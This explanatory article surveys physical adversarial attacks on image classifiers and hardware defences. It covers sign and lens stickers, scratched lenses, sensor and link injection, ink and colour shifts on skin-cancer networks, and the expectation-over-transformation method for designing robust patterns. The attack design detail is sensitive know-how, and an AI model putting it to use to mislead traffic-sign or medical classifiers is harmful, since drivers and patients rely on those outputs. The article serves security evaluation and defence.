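# Physical attacks on the sensors that AI relies on, and hardware checks on medical images and devices

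## What is a physical-stage attack on an AI system?

A physical-stage attack is a deliberate change to a scene, its lighting, the camera's optics or the sensor's surroundings, made before the signal becomes digital data, to make an AI system give a wrong answer. A sticker on a road sign or a film over a lens can be such an attack. A digital-stage attack has the same aim but alters the data after the sensor has produced it, for instance by editing the image file. Both matter whenever people act on an image classifier's output, such as a driver who follows the speed limit shown on the dashboard or a clinic that responds when software flags a mole as suspicious.

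Physical-stage attacks call for different defences from attacks that alter data after the sensor has recorded it. Engineers have well-tried ways of showing that nobody has altered a piece of data since a given moment. These methods don't detect a physical-stage attack, because it happens before that moment and the resulting file is exactly what the sensor produced.

### One photograph along the capture chain

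An AI program can sort close-up photographs of moles taken in a clinic into benign and malignant. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues trained such a program for *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), using a public collection of dermoscopic photographs (close-ups of skin taken through a magnifier, usually with its own light). The capture chain runs from the scene through the lighting, optics, sensor, internal data link, image processing and stored file to the AI model. An attacker can interfere at four points before any file exists: the scene, the lighting and optics, the sensor, and the link behind the sensor.

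In a scene attack, the attacker changes what is in front of the camera, for example by putting ink or make-up on the skin. This requires access to the patient, who may well be the attacker, but not to the device. Recapture is a cruder method in which someone points a genuine camera at a screen or print, such as a picture of somebody else's mole. In the best-known scene attack, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and their classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign.

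An attacker in the room can also move a lamp or cast a shadow, and one left alone with the camera for a few minutes can smear, cover or scratch the lens. Neither has to touch any software. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, describes an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier read it as 80 km/h.

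Each pixel in the sensor turns light into electric charge, and a readout circuit turns the charge into numbers. An attacker can disturb that conversion, or the parts around it, with light, sound or electromagnetic signals. The attacker needs suitable equipment within range, but often doesn't need to touch the device. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025) gives the example of ultrasound aimed at a car camera's stabiliser, the part that keeps the picture steady. The ultrasound blurs the images, so the system detects objects far less well.

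The fourth point of attack is the internal wiring that carries the image from the sensor to the processor. In many devices this link follows a standard called MIPI (Mobile Industry Processor Interface). An injection attack feeds false data into the link, and the system treats it as the sensor's output. Oyama, Hagizaki and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of an Image Tampering Detection System with a CMOS Image Sensor*, list three methods that researchers have reported: forcing electrical faults on the link, inserting a device that receives the data and sends on an altered version, and interfering from outside with electromagnetic signals. The first two require physical access to the circuitry. In their example, a fault attack added a small mark to the corner of each frame, which made the AI model misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign. This worked only because the attacker had already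 corrupted the model's training data so that the mark would trigger that answer.

By the definitions above, the stage of an attack depends on where in the chain the image becomes false. An attack on the link therefore belongs to the digital stage, even when the attacker uses an antenna, because the sensor has already produced correct data.

Later, the processor corrects colours and compresses the picture, the clinic stores the file, and a network may carry it to the model. An attacker at these stages needs what Gupta and Passerone call privileged access, meaning the ability to modify stored data, software or the model's parameters. One route is malicious software on the device, which Oyama and colleagues note could also skip a security check instead of defeating it. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018 that the medical imaging pipeline has potential attackers at many points, and that verifying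 images at every stage would be very costly.

### From altered files to altered objects

The research began with image files, at the far end of the chain. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a neural network $f$ classified correctly. For each image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they searched for the smallest change $r$ such that $f(x+r)=l$, with $x+r$ still a valid image. The change $r$ is an adversarial perturbation, and they named the altered image an adversarial example. On photographs, the changes were too small for a person to notice.

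Such a perturbation is very different from ordinary noise. In a test on handwritten digits, the group added so much random noise that people could hardly read the digits, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations about a sixteenth as strong, computed for that network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

The group needed the network's internals to compute them, so this is a white-box attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box attacks as those by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit inputs and look at the answers. NIST calls everything in between grey-box. It wants defences tested against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design the attack around it, because the field has a history of publishing defences that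 stronger attacks later broke.

Black-box attacks are possible largely because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that if one network misclassifies an adversarial image, another often will too. When Szegedy and colleagues tested digits perturbed for one network on a different one, error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

All of this assumed that the attacker could give the model a file directly. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether adversarial images would still work if they reached the model through a camera. They printed the images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone under normal indoor light, cropped the photos and gave them to the classifier. With their simplest method at its strongest setting, the classifier got about two thirds of the photographed images wrong. It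 also got about a fifth of the unaltered pictures wrong after they were printed and photographed in the same way, so the attack accounts for only part of the error rate.

The subtler methods did much worse. One of them made the classifier fail on 99% of images supplied as files, but only 40% once the images had been printed and photographed. The classifier also failed on 29% of unaltered pictures that had gone through the same printer and phone, so printing and photographing removed most of the attack's effect.

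After that result, researchers turned to changes that a camera would reliably pick up, which people can usually see as well. Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers look like graffiti, on the theory that drivers ignore graffiti. Others printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition, or 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. The stickers produced the intended wrong label in every laboratory photograph of the stop sign and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Eykholt and colleagues had trained the classifier themselves, had full access to it, and gave it images already cropped to the sign. A detector is harder to fool because it first has to find the sign in the whole street scene, and another group soon reported that current detectors were not fooled. Eykholt's group then extended its method to fool a detector as well.

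Finlayson and colleagues brought medicine into the discussion in 2018. They argued that a physical attack on a medical image has to withstand less variation than one on a car, because staff take medical images with set positioning and exposure. They were replying to sceptics who had said that changing distances, angles and light would make physical attacks on cars a curiosity. Their argument is plausible for a mole under a dermatoscope, but their experiments started from existing image files and so did not test it physically.

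The last step in this history was to alter the camera instead of the object. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) placed a mostly transparent sticker with a few faint dots over a lens, which made a classifier mistake a keyboard for a computer mouse from most viewpoints. Across five pairs of objects and intended wrong labels, the sticker worked about half the time. The pattern has to be designed to work as a set of blurs, because dots that close to a lens cannot be in focus. A sticker on a lens affects only that camera, but does so wherever the camera goes, while a sticker on a sign affects every camera that passes it.

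Seven years later, *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that needs no sticker. It uses small scratches on a lens or its protective cover, which look like ordinary wear and have almost no effect until a bright compact light, such as a headlight, strikes them. The scratch then produces a streak across the image, causing software that estimates distance from a single picture to make errors. In simulations on a public set of driving scenes, vehicles appeared up to 32% closer or 36% farther away than in the unaltered images, though typical shifts were smaller. Tests with real acrylic and glass covers also produced substantial errors. The attack falls between white-box and black-box, since the attacker has approximate knowledge of the camera and the type of model. The attacker needs unattended access only once, for about as long as a routine service,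 and has left by the time the attack takes effect.

### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack changes the model's output as intended. It depends heavily on what counts as an attempt, which could be a single video frame or a whole drive past a sign.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) took published sticker attacks that hide a sign from recognition software and tried them on four commercial car models, without any knowledge of the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, stand-in model and car, 28 showed no effect. The other two worked every time, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

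Part of the explanation appears to be that the commercial systems kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the system might detect it. Suppose there are ten such moments, and the attack has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each (real video frames are not quite independent). The chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is then $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to register a sign that does not exist, because one success is enough. Even a 10% chance at each of ten moments gives about a 65% chance overall. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of published hiding attacks along these lines, some fell from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the model.

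Given these figures, an attack's success rate in one setting may overstate or understate its success in another. A program that judges a mole from one photograph, for example, has no earlier frames to use, so an attack only has to work on that one image.

### Hashes, MACs, signatures and roots of trust

The hardware defences proposed against tampering rely on a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and in practice changing even one pixel of an image always changes this value. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who replaces the image can replace the hash too.

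A message authentication code (MAC) solves that problem with a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The sender computes a short tag from the data and the key, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the two tags do not match, the data has changed. An attacker without the key cannot produce a valid tag for an altered image.

Because both parties hold the same key, a MAC cannot prove to an outsider which of them made it. A digital signature identifies its signer, who makes it with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. This matters for a photograph that may pass from a clinic to an insurer or a court.

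All of these depend on the key staying secret. A hardware root of trust is a component that holds keys software cannot read, and all later security checks depend on it. When a device starts up, for example, the root of trust can verify the first piece of software, which then checks the next. If an attacker breaks the root of trust, the checks built on it are no longer reliable.

Oyama and colleagues built a prototype that computes a message authentication code (MAC) on the sensor side, before the image travels over the internal link. If someone alters the image on that link, the MAC no longer matches, and in their experiments the check caught the change. If someone instead inks a mole before the same camera photographs it, the check correctly passes, because nobody has altered the data. A photograph of a print of another patient's mole would also pass. So would a picture taken through a scratched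 lens, since the attacker described by He and colleagues leaves the electronics, firmware and data path untouched. A hardware check like this can show which device produced an image and that the data has not changed since, but in these three cases it would not detect the tampering because it happened before the light reached the sensor.

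## How is a pattern designed to survive the camera?

An attacker who can give a file directly to a model has a clear calculation to solve. Let $x$ be the image, $y$ the correct answer and $f$ the model. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to $y$, so it is about 0.1 when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, and 4.6 when it gives it 1%. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible, while moving no pixel value by more than a small limit $\epsilon$:

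$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

With white-box access, an attacker can find a pattern quickly by calculating which way to move each pixel value to raise the loss. The simplest method that Kurakin and colleagues tested moves every value once, by the full $\epsilon$. Their iterative methods take many small steps and recalculate the directions after each one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so shifts that nobody would notice can add up to a large change in the model's output.

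### What the camera does to the change

The solution depends on exact pixel values, which a camera does not reproduce. If the camera tilts or moves, the pattern lands on different pixels. From farther away, several elements of the pattern fall into one pixel and average out. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, studied printed decals meant to hide vehicles from drones. At the resolution they designed for, a decal 2 metres wide spans only about 36 pixels, so detail finer than a pixel is lost.

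Blur has a similar effect at close range, since a slightly brightened pixel next to a slightly darkened one averages back to the original. Exposure multiplies all the pixel values together by the same factor. Printers also add error. When Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the colours came out about 46% less vivid on average than requested. The camera's software then removes noise, sharpens and compresses the image, and noise removal is meant to take out faint, irregular textures.

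Kurakin and colleagues measured some of these effects separately by applying one kind of distortion at a time and counting how many adversarial images the model classified correctly again. Changes of brightness and contrast corrected fewer than 5% of the classifications for two of their attack methods and fewer than 20% for the third. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression weakened the attack far more, correcting up to 80% or 90% of the classifications for images made by iterative methods.

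Kurakin and colleagues also selected images that the model misclassified with high confidence as digital files, then printed and photographed them. To their surprise, when the images were made with iterative methods, these attacks survived less often than those on randomly chosen images. With one method at its strongest setting, printing and photographing undid 60% of the selected attacks but only 40% of the others. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that very confident errors often rely on delicate combinations of pixel values that a photograph does not preserve.

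### Averaging over capture conditions

The standard remedy is to include the camera in the calculation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called their method expectation over transformation. In its simplest form, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(f(t(x,\delta)),\, y)\big]$$

with $\delta$ still limited in size. Here $t$ is one set of capture conditions, such as a camera tilted by ten degrees in dim light, and $t(x,\delta)$ is the picture that the model would then receive of object $x$ carrying pattern $\delta$. $T$ is the range of conditions that the attacker expects, with a probability for each, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that range. The other symbols mean what they did before.

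The program can't compute this average exactly, so it estimates it from samples. At each step it draws a few random conditions, simulates the resulting pictures, calculates how each element of the pattern affects the average loss, and adjusts the pattern slightly. The simulation must be differentiable for the program to calculate these effects. This is relatively simple for a solid object because, once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel in the rendered picture is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface, plus a constant.

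To get a particular wrong label, Athalye and colleagues maximised the average log-probability of that label minus a penalty for visible change. They first tested the method in simulation on 1,000 images with randomly chosen wrong labels. The classifier gave the intended label 96.4% of the time across random rotations, scalings, shifts, brightness changes and noise. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each while walking around them. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and got it right in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and got it right in 10. It made no errors on unaltered prints of either object, so the pattern was responsible, although two objects and one white-box classifier are a small sample.

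A pattern that must work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object. For example, Athalye and colleagues explain that a pattern can be fainter if it only has to withstand rotation than if it must also withstand shifting and rescaling. If the range is too wide, no pattern works. This gives some support to Finlayson and colleagues' argument that standardised medical photography leaves an attacker fewer conditions to cover.

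The method also defeats defences that randomly rotate or blur each image before the model receives it, because an adaptive attacker can add those random changes to $T$.

Some of the conditions simulated during design matter much more than others. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, designed patches with different versions of expectation over transformation and tested them in computer reconstructions of real scenes. Patches designed without it worked almost only near the original viewpoint. Including changes of angle, position and scale produced most of the improvement, while including only blur, noise and compression produced almost none. Kurakin and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, but they tested a faint texture that covered the whole picture, with the camera pointed almost straight at the page. A bold patch survives some blur, but from the side it becomes narrower and distorted.

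### Dots on a lens

A lens sticker gives the attacker very little control over fine detail, because each dot appears in the picture as a soft, see-through blob. Li and colleagues described the blob as a blend, in which a pixel with original value $x$ becomes

$$(1-\alpha)x + \alpha c$$

where $c$ is the colour of the dot and $\alpha$ its opacity, from 0 for no effect to 1 for complete cover. The opacity is highest at the centre of the blob and fades towards its edge. For several dots, the formula applies once per dot.

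This formula allows many blobs that are impossible to make. Li and colleagues therefore photographed the same scene with and without a real printed dot, and adjusted the formula until it reproduced the difference. After doing this for 50 dots, they fixed the size, opacity and fading, which left only the position of each dot and a choice of ten colours. Printing smaller dots would not have given them finer control, because below a certain size, a smaller dot on the lens produces a fainter blob of the same width.

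One sticker has to work on every picture the camera takes. To design the sticker that makes a classifier label keyboards as computer mice, Li and colleagues averaged the loss over about 1,000 photographs of keyboards. The photographs already varied in angle and lighting, so averaging over them served much the same purpose as the simulated conditions in Athalye's method. A change that works across many images is called a universal perturbation. Researchers have since tried lens stickers on commercial skin cancer apps and a universal pattern on pathology images.

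In simulation, six dots cut the classifier's accuracy on keyboard photographs from 85% to 48%, and the classifier labelled 36% of the photographs as mice. Li and colleagues then put real stickers on a camera and filmed a keyboard, a street sign and a coffee mug, with 1,000 frames for each of the five stickers. The classifier gave the intended wrong label in 43% to 61% of frames, depending on the sticker, and the correct label in 27% on average. The 49.6% figure in the paper's abstract comes from a simulation with ten dots, not from these physical tests.

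Oddly, the real stickers worked better than the simulated ones. One likely reason is that each video showed a single object, so its 1,000 frames are far from 1,000 independent tests. The published results also give no figures for the same objects filmed without a sticker, which makes the drop in correct answers hard to interpret. The wrong labels are better evidence of the stickers' effect, because an awkward angle alone can cause errors but would rarely lead a classifier to label a street sign a guitar pick in 605 frames out of 1,000.

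### An invented example with changing exposure

The blending formula makes it possible to follow an attack by hand. The example here is invented, and far cruder than any real skin program. Suppose a program measures the brightness of a mole photograph on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates

$$\text{score} = 10 \times \text{brightness} - 5.2$$

A positive score means "suspicious". A mole with brightness 0.60 scores 0.8, so the program flags it.

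The attacker adds a dark, faint dot with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $c = 0.1$, which for simplicity covers the whole measured area evenly. The brightness becomes $0.8 \times 0.60 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.50$ and the score falls to −0.2, so the program no longer flags the mole. If the camera takes the same picture with 25% more exposure, the light from the mole and the dot rises together, bringing the brightness to 0.625 and the score to 1.05, and the attack fails.

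To succeed at both exposures, the dot must keep the brightness below 0.52 even in the brighter picture:

$$1.25 \times (0.60 - 0.5\alpha) < 0.52$$

This requires $\alpha$ above about 0.37. A dot of that strength darkens the normal picture by 31% instead of 17%, so a person is more likely to notice it. The table lists the scores for a dot slightly stronger than the minimum.

| Exposure | No dot | Dot with α = 0.2 | Dot with α = 0.4 |
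|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| 25% more | 2.3 | 1.05 | −0.2 |
| 20% less | −0.4 | −1.2 | −2.0 |

An attacker who only wanted the average of the normal and brighter scores to be negative could stop at $\alpha = 0.28$. The normal score would then be −0.6 and the brighter score 0.55, so the attack would still fail in the brighter picture. Expectation over transformation also uses an average, so it can produce a pattern that works well on average but fails in particular conditions.

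At 20% less exposure, the program misses the mole even without a dot. Anyone testing a sticker only in that light would record a success that the sticker hadn't caused. Good experiments therefore include a comparison. Shrestha and colleagues subtract the failure rate for an ordinary decal of the same size. When any wrong answer counts as a success, Yuan and Zhang subtract the failure rate without a patch.

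### One picture, two cameras

Even at the same exposure, two cameras can give different pixel values for the same scene because they differ in their lenses and in their image signal processors, the chips that turn raw sensor readings into a colour picture. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), Phan, Mannan and Heide used these differences to make pictures that mislead a classifier through one camera but not through another.

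The processing inside a commercial chip is secret, so an attacker can't calculate how a change to the scene will affect the output. Phan and colleagues collected examples of inputs and outputs and trained a neural network on them to imitate the camera. They then searched for a change that would make the classifier give a chosen wrong label through camera A but keep its original answer through camera B. The program alternated between improving these two results.

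To test the effect of optics, Phan and colleagues showed the altered images on a monitor and photographed them through two different lenses, with the same processing chip and classifier behind both. Attacks designed for the first lens succeeded 90.7% of the time through that lens but changed the answer only 4.5% of the time through the second. For attacks designed for the second lens, the figures were 91.5% and 5.2%. They think the patterns rely on levels of fine detail that one lens transmits better than the other.

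Their test of processing chips gave similar results, with 92% to 98% success on the intended chip and under 5% on the others. They called it a physical attack, but it belongs to the digital stage by the definitions used here, because they altered raw data that a sensor had already recorded. When they did not require attacks to spare other cameras, an attack designed for one of the two commercial chips worked on the other about 30% of the time, even though the classifier was the same.

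A camera can also strengthen an attack. Phan and colleagues tried their method on a classifier that other researchers had trained to resist perturbations up to a set size. The attack succeeded up to 58.2% of the time, compared with 26.6% in the defence's original tests, because the lens and chip amplified the perturbation beyond the size the classifier was trained to resist.

These conditions favoured the attacker, because the camera stood on a tripod facing a monitor and each image had its own perturbation. Nobody can repaint a real mole that precisely. Even so, the results make it hard to apply a safety test of one device to another. If a clinic tests its software with one camera and then buys a different one, its patients and any attacker are dealing with a partly new system.

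### Attacking an unknown model

Most of these experiments gave the attacker full access to the model. A black-box attacker, who lacks this access, has to rely on transfer between models. The attacker obtains or trains a substitute model, designs the pattern against it with white-box methods, and hopes the pattern also works on the real target. A common explanation is that models trained on similar data come to rely on similar features.

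Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated transfer through a camera in 2016. They showed printed adversarial images to a phone app that ran a different classifier from the one the images were made to fool, and the app gave wrong labels. They did not measure a success rate. In Wang and colleagues' later tests on commercial cars, most attacks had no effect, which suggests that transfer can be unreliable against a finished product.

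To measure transfer, Shrestha and colleagues designed decals with full access to two models and tested them on eleven, including those two, in simulated aerial pictures. The table gives results for the decal limited to colours their printer could produce, averaged over three runs of the design process. An attack succeeded if the model failed to locate a vehicle that it had located without the decal.

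| Model | Attacker's access | Success with the decal | Success with an ordinary decal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B0 | Full | 14.7% | 0.1% |
| SegFormer-B2 | None | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepLabv3-R101 | None | 77.5% | 17.3% |
| RetinaNet | Full | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| YOLOv8n | None | 4.4% | 3.7% |

The decal worked far better on DeepLabv3, which the attacker had never used, than on either of the two models it was designed against. It had almost no effect on SegFormer-B2, a larger relative of one of those two. An attacker who can't try the pattern on the real target would therefore have trouble predicting the result. So would a defender, who can take little reassurance from knowing that an attack was designed for another model.

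Averaging over models as well as capture conditions can improve a pattern's odds, because the pattern then has to mislead several substitute models at once. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) takes this approach. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) similarly aims for an attack that works across cameras as well as classifiers, because someone who tampers with a road sign can't obtain live images from the camera of an approaching car.

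### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The core method has changed little since 2017. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), which concerns face recognition, still describes expectation over transformation as the standard way to design physical attacks. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) uses this method to train a generator, a neural network that produces patches for the edges of traffic signs, so the attacker does not have to solve a new optimisation problem for each sign. Much of the other recent progress comes from representing the physical world more accurately when researchers design and test patterns.

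Shrestha and colleagues calculated their decal using the measured colours of their own printer, whereas earlier work had assumed a generic set of printable colours. Restricting the decal to the printer's colours weakened the attack on some models but strengthened it on three of the six models that label every pixel from a fixed list of categories. Further tests showed that the increase was not due to the printer's colours being duller or fewer, and the reason remains unknown.

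Their work also shows that a single pattern for all vehicles and viewpoints is less effective than one designed for each picture. On 24 simulated pictures, printable decals designed separately for each picture hid the vehicle every time, while a single printable decal hid it in 42% of the pictures. The result for separate decals is a theoretical upper limit, because a real attacker has to print the decal before the drone takes its picture.

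Yuan and Zhang tested patches in a three-dimensional reconstruction of a real scene, built from photographs. They attached the patch to a surface in the reconstruction and generated pictures from new positions. The usual shortcut is to distort a flat image of the patch to suit a new viewpoint and paste it onto a photograph. To check the results, they printed patches, fixed them to objects such as a stop sign and a laptop in seven real scenes, and took about 300 photographs of each scene. The printed patches succeeded in 45.3% of photographs, compared with predictions of 46.0% from the reconstruction and 51.7% from the flat method.

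The overall averages make the flat method look better than it is. For photographs taken from less than a metre away and more than 45 degrees to the side, it predicted 59.9% success, but the real patches succeeded 0.2% of the time. The reconstruction predicted zero. Beyond 3 metres, the reconstruction overestimated success for nearly head-on views, predicting 42% when the real figure was 25%. The real patches could still succeed at steep angles, and did so in 67% of steeply angled photographs taken from one to three metres away. Yuan and Zhang do not explain why this rate was so much higher than at less than a metre, but the mix of objects may have differed between the two distances.

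Physical tests remain much smaller than simulated ones. Shrestha and colleagues printed their decals at reduced scale, put them on model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without one. None of the attacks succeeded. They calculate that the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, which corresponds to about 21 attempts at the usual 95% confidence level. Their simulation had predicted 12.1%, which is within that limit, so the experiment was too small to show whether the simulation was wrong.

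## Can marks, lighting or a lens sticker mislead skin cancer AI?

Marks drawn beside a mole and patterned stickers on a phone camera have both changed the answers of skin cancer AI in physical experiments. The evidence on lighting is less direct, because researchers have mostly changed the colours and brightness of photographs already taken. It is also hard to tell how much of each effect comes from the attack itself, because these programs can change their answers when a doctor draws on the skin with a surgical pen or takes a second photograph.

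### Dots and lines on the skin

Kügler and colleagues (2019) drew dots and lines near skin lesions (moles and other distinct patches of skin) on 8 participants, and collected 51 images without marks and 111 with them. They tested five architectures (ways of arranging a network's layers) and trained five networks with each. Training involves random choices, so networks with the same architecture can classify the same image differently, and a weakness in only one of them might be due to chance.

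On average, the marks cut accuracy by 30.8%. They changed half of all decisions, and red acrylic dots changed about 70%. The share of changed decisions can exceed the loss of accuracy because some changes correct a wrong answer. Anyone could draw marks this simple without knowing which network would classify the picture.

The 25 networks made 2,775 decisions about 111 marked images, but those images showed the skin of only eight people. None of the lesions was a suspected melanoma, so the experiment couldn't show whether a mark could hide a cancer. The lesions also weren't confirmed by histology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. This weakens the accuracy figure more than the count of changed decisions, because only accuracy depends on knowing what the lesions were.

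### Surgical ink

Doctors put ink on skin for ordinary reasons, such as marking a mole before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested how such ink affects a network that had European approval as a medical device. They photographed 130 lesions without ink and again with marks from a violet surgical pen, then cropped the marked images to the mole. The counts in this table are calculated from their published percentages.

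| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Benign moles flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| With ink, cropped to the mole | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms, but the network still ranked the lesions fairly well. Its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen benign mole, fell only slightly. The ink raised the scores, which pushed many benign moles past the fixed threshold for a warning, but most melanomas still scored higher than those moles. Someone who looked only at the AUC would therefore think the ink was nearly harmless.

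The training images are the probable cause. If pictures of melanomas contain surgical marks more often than pictures of harmless moles, a network can learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer. Winkler and colleagues suggest that this happened here, and maps of the pixels that most influenced the score also linked the marks to the false alarms. An attacker could get such a network to flag a harmless mole by adding ink beside it. Violet ink would not help hide a melanoma from this network, which flagged all 23 melanomas with ink beside them and 22 without it.

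Cropping worked very well, and even gave fewer false alarms than the photographs without ink. Other things around the mole may also have misled the network, although the change in framing could also explain the result. Cropping can't remove a mark on the mole itself, a colour cast or the blur from a lens sticker.

Developers can also train a network to rely less on features they don't want it to use. *Skin Deep Unlearning* describes methods for doing this and reports that they reasonably mitigated the bias from surgical marks and rulers. Such training may help with accidental bias, because designers can list the things that commonly appear in clinical photographs. But an attacker can choose something that isn't on the list, and a network trained to ignore violet ink and rulers will not necessarily ignore red paint.

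### Colour and lighting

A change in colour balance is much simpler than the pixel-by-pixel perturbations that attackers add to files. It roughly multiplies all the red values in a picture by one factor, the green values by another and the blue values by a third. The attacker can choose only these three numbers, but blur and distance do little to weaken their effect because it doesn't depend on which pixel a detail lands on.

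Du-Harpur and colleagues searched for harmful changes of this kind and reported their results in *Clinically Relevant Vulnerabilities of Deep Machine Learning Systems for Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2021), a letter to the *Journal of Investigative Dermatology*. Their search method, differential evolution, starts with candidate colour shifts, combines them to make new ones, keeps those that work better and repeats. It uses only the network's outputs, so a black-box attacker could use it. They found subtle shifts that made a network misclassify images when distinguishing melanomas from benign moles.

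They also found that rotating an image could produce a wrong answer. Healio's *Researchers find flaws in convolutional neural networks for melanoma diagnosis* (2020), a news report published before the letter's print date, adds that the group retrained the network on different data and saw similar weaknesses. The problem therefore wasn't limited to one set of training images.

Du-Harpur and colleagues carried out these attacks at the digital stage, by altering existing images. A coloured lamp could shift the colours in the same direction, but a phone camera usually corrects for the colour of the light and might cancel much of the change. A dermatoscope is even harder to mislead this way because it normally sits close to the skin and supplies its own light. An app that photographs bare skin in an ordinary room is probably more vulnerable to a change of lamp, though the colour-balance experiment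 didn't test this.

Colour can also affect accuracy without an attacker. According to Healio, the accuracy of skin cancer networks varied depending on whether the pictures were taken with an iPhone, a Samsung phone or a digital camera, and Du-Harpur and colleagues thought that colour balance might explain part of the difference. Phan and colleagues had to design attacks that worked through one camera and failed through another, whereas here changing the camera was enough to affect accuracy. Du-Harpur and colleagues recommended that clinics standardise how they take pictures and that developers retrain networks on adversarial images.

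### When a second photograph changes the answer

The most detailed evidence on ordinary variation in photographs comes from Maria Wei's group at the University of California, San Francisco. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained networks to distinguish melanomas from benign moles and checked that the networks performed about as well as dermatologists. They then tested the networks on several photographs of the same lesion and on altered copies of single photographs.

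One set of images came from patients whom doctors at a veterans' hospital had referred for remote diagnosis, and it included more than one photograph of 79 lesions. The main network flagged 24 of these lesions (30%) in one photograph and cleared them in another. Not all of the photographs were strict repeats, because clinics usually photograph a lesion from several angles and at different magnifications, sometimes with a dermatoscope and sometimes without. But in the group's published example, the network gave contradictory answers for similar-looking photographs taken one after another in a single session.

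The altered copies allowed a cleaner test because only the chosen change differed. Young and colleagues rotated the pictures, flipped them horizontally and adjusted their brightness and contrast. Depending on the set of images, between 6.5% and 22% of lesions got a wrong answer in at least one version. In the set from the veterans' hospital, the answer was inconsistent for 16 of 101 lesions. A mole has no correct way up, so rotating the picture would give a dermatologist no reason to change a diagnosis.

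Most of the changes in the network's scores were small, and half were 1.4 percentage points or less. But the network's decision depends on a threshold, which the group had set at a melanoma probability of 20.9% for the veterans' hospital images to match the dermatologists' sensitivity. An increase of one point is enough to trigger a warning for a mole that scored 20%. Trying many versions of each picture also makes it more likely that at least one will cross the threshold.

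The networks' failures on these changes were surprising because their training had already included rotated pictures and pictures with altered brightness and contrast. Young and colleagues suggest that there are endless ways to transform an image, and training covers only some of them. They also tried averaging the networks' scores over several altered copies of each picture, but this did not make them better at ranking melanomas above benign moles.

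The network's confidence was a poor guide to these problems. Based on its performance during development, Young and colleagues expected it to be 90.7% accurate on the veterans' hospital images, but its accuracy was 77.2%. It was also as confident about two other skin conditions absent from its training data as it was about melanomas. The patients were mostly older and white, and the group had built the networks to expose weaknesses, not for clinical use. A finished product might do better, but good agreement with dermatologists on a standard test would not be enough to show that it did.

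### What accidental failures mean for the attacks

This fragility is very easy to exploit. For the 24 lesions with contradictory results, someone could have got the answer they wanted just by choosing which photograph to submit. If each new photograph of a borderline mole had an independent 10% chance of getting the other answer, someone who took five would have about a 41% chance of getting that answer at least once. There would be no ink or sticker to find, and a hardware check would correctly confirm that the chosen photograph is genuine.

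When a network's answer changes after somebody draws a dot, the cause may be the dot, or it may be a slightly different angle or brightness in the second photograph. Such differences may explain some of the changed decisions in Kügler and colleagues' experiment. The 30% from the veterans' hospital can't simply be subtracted from their results, because the networks were different and a lesion counted towards the 30% if the answer differed between any of its photographs, however many there were.

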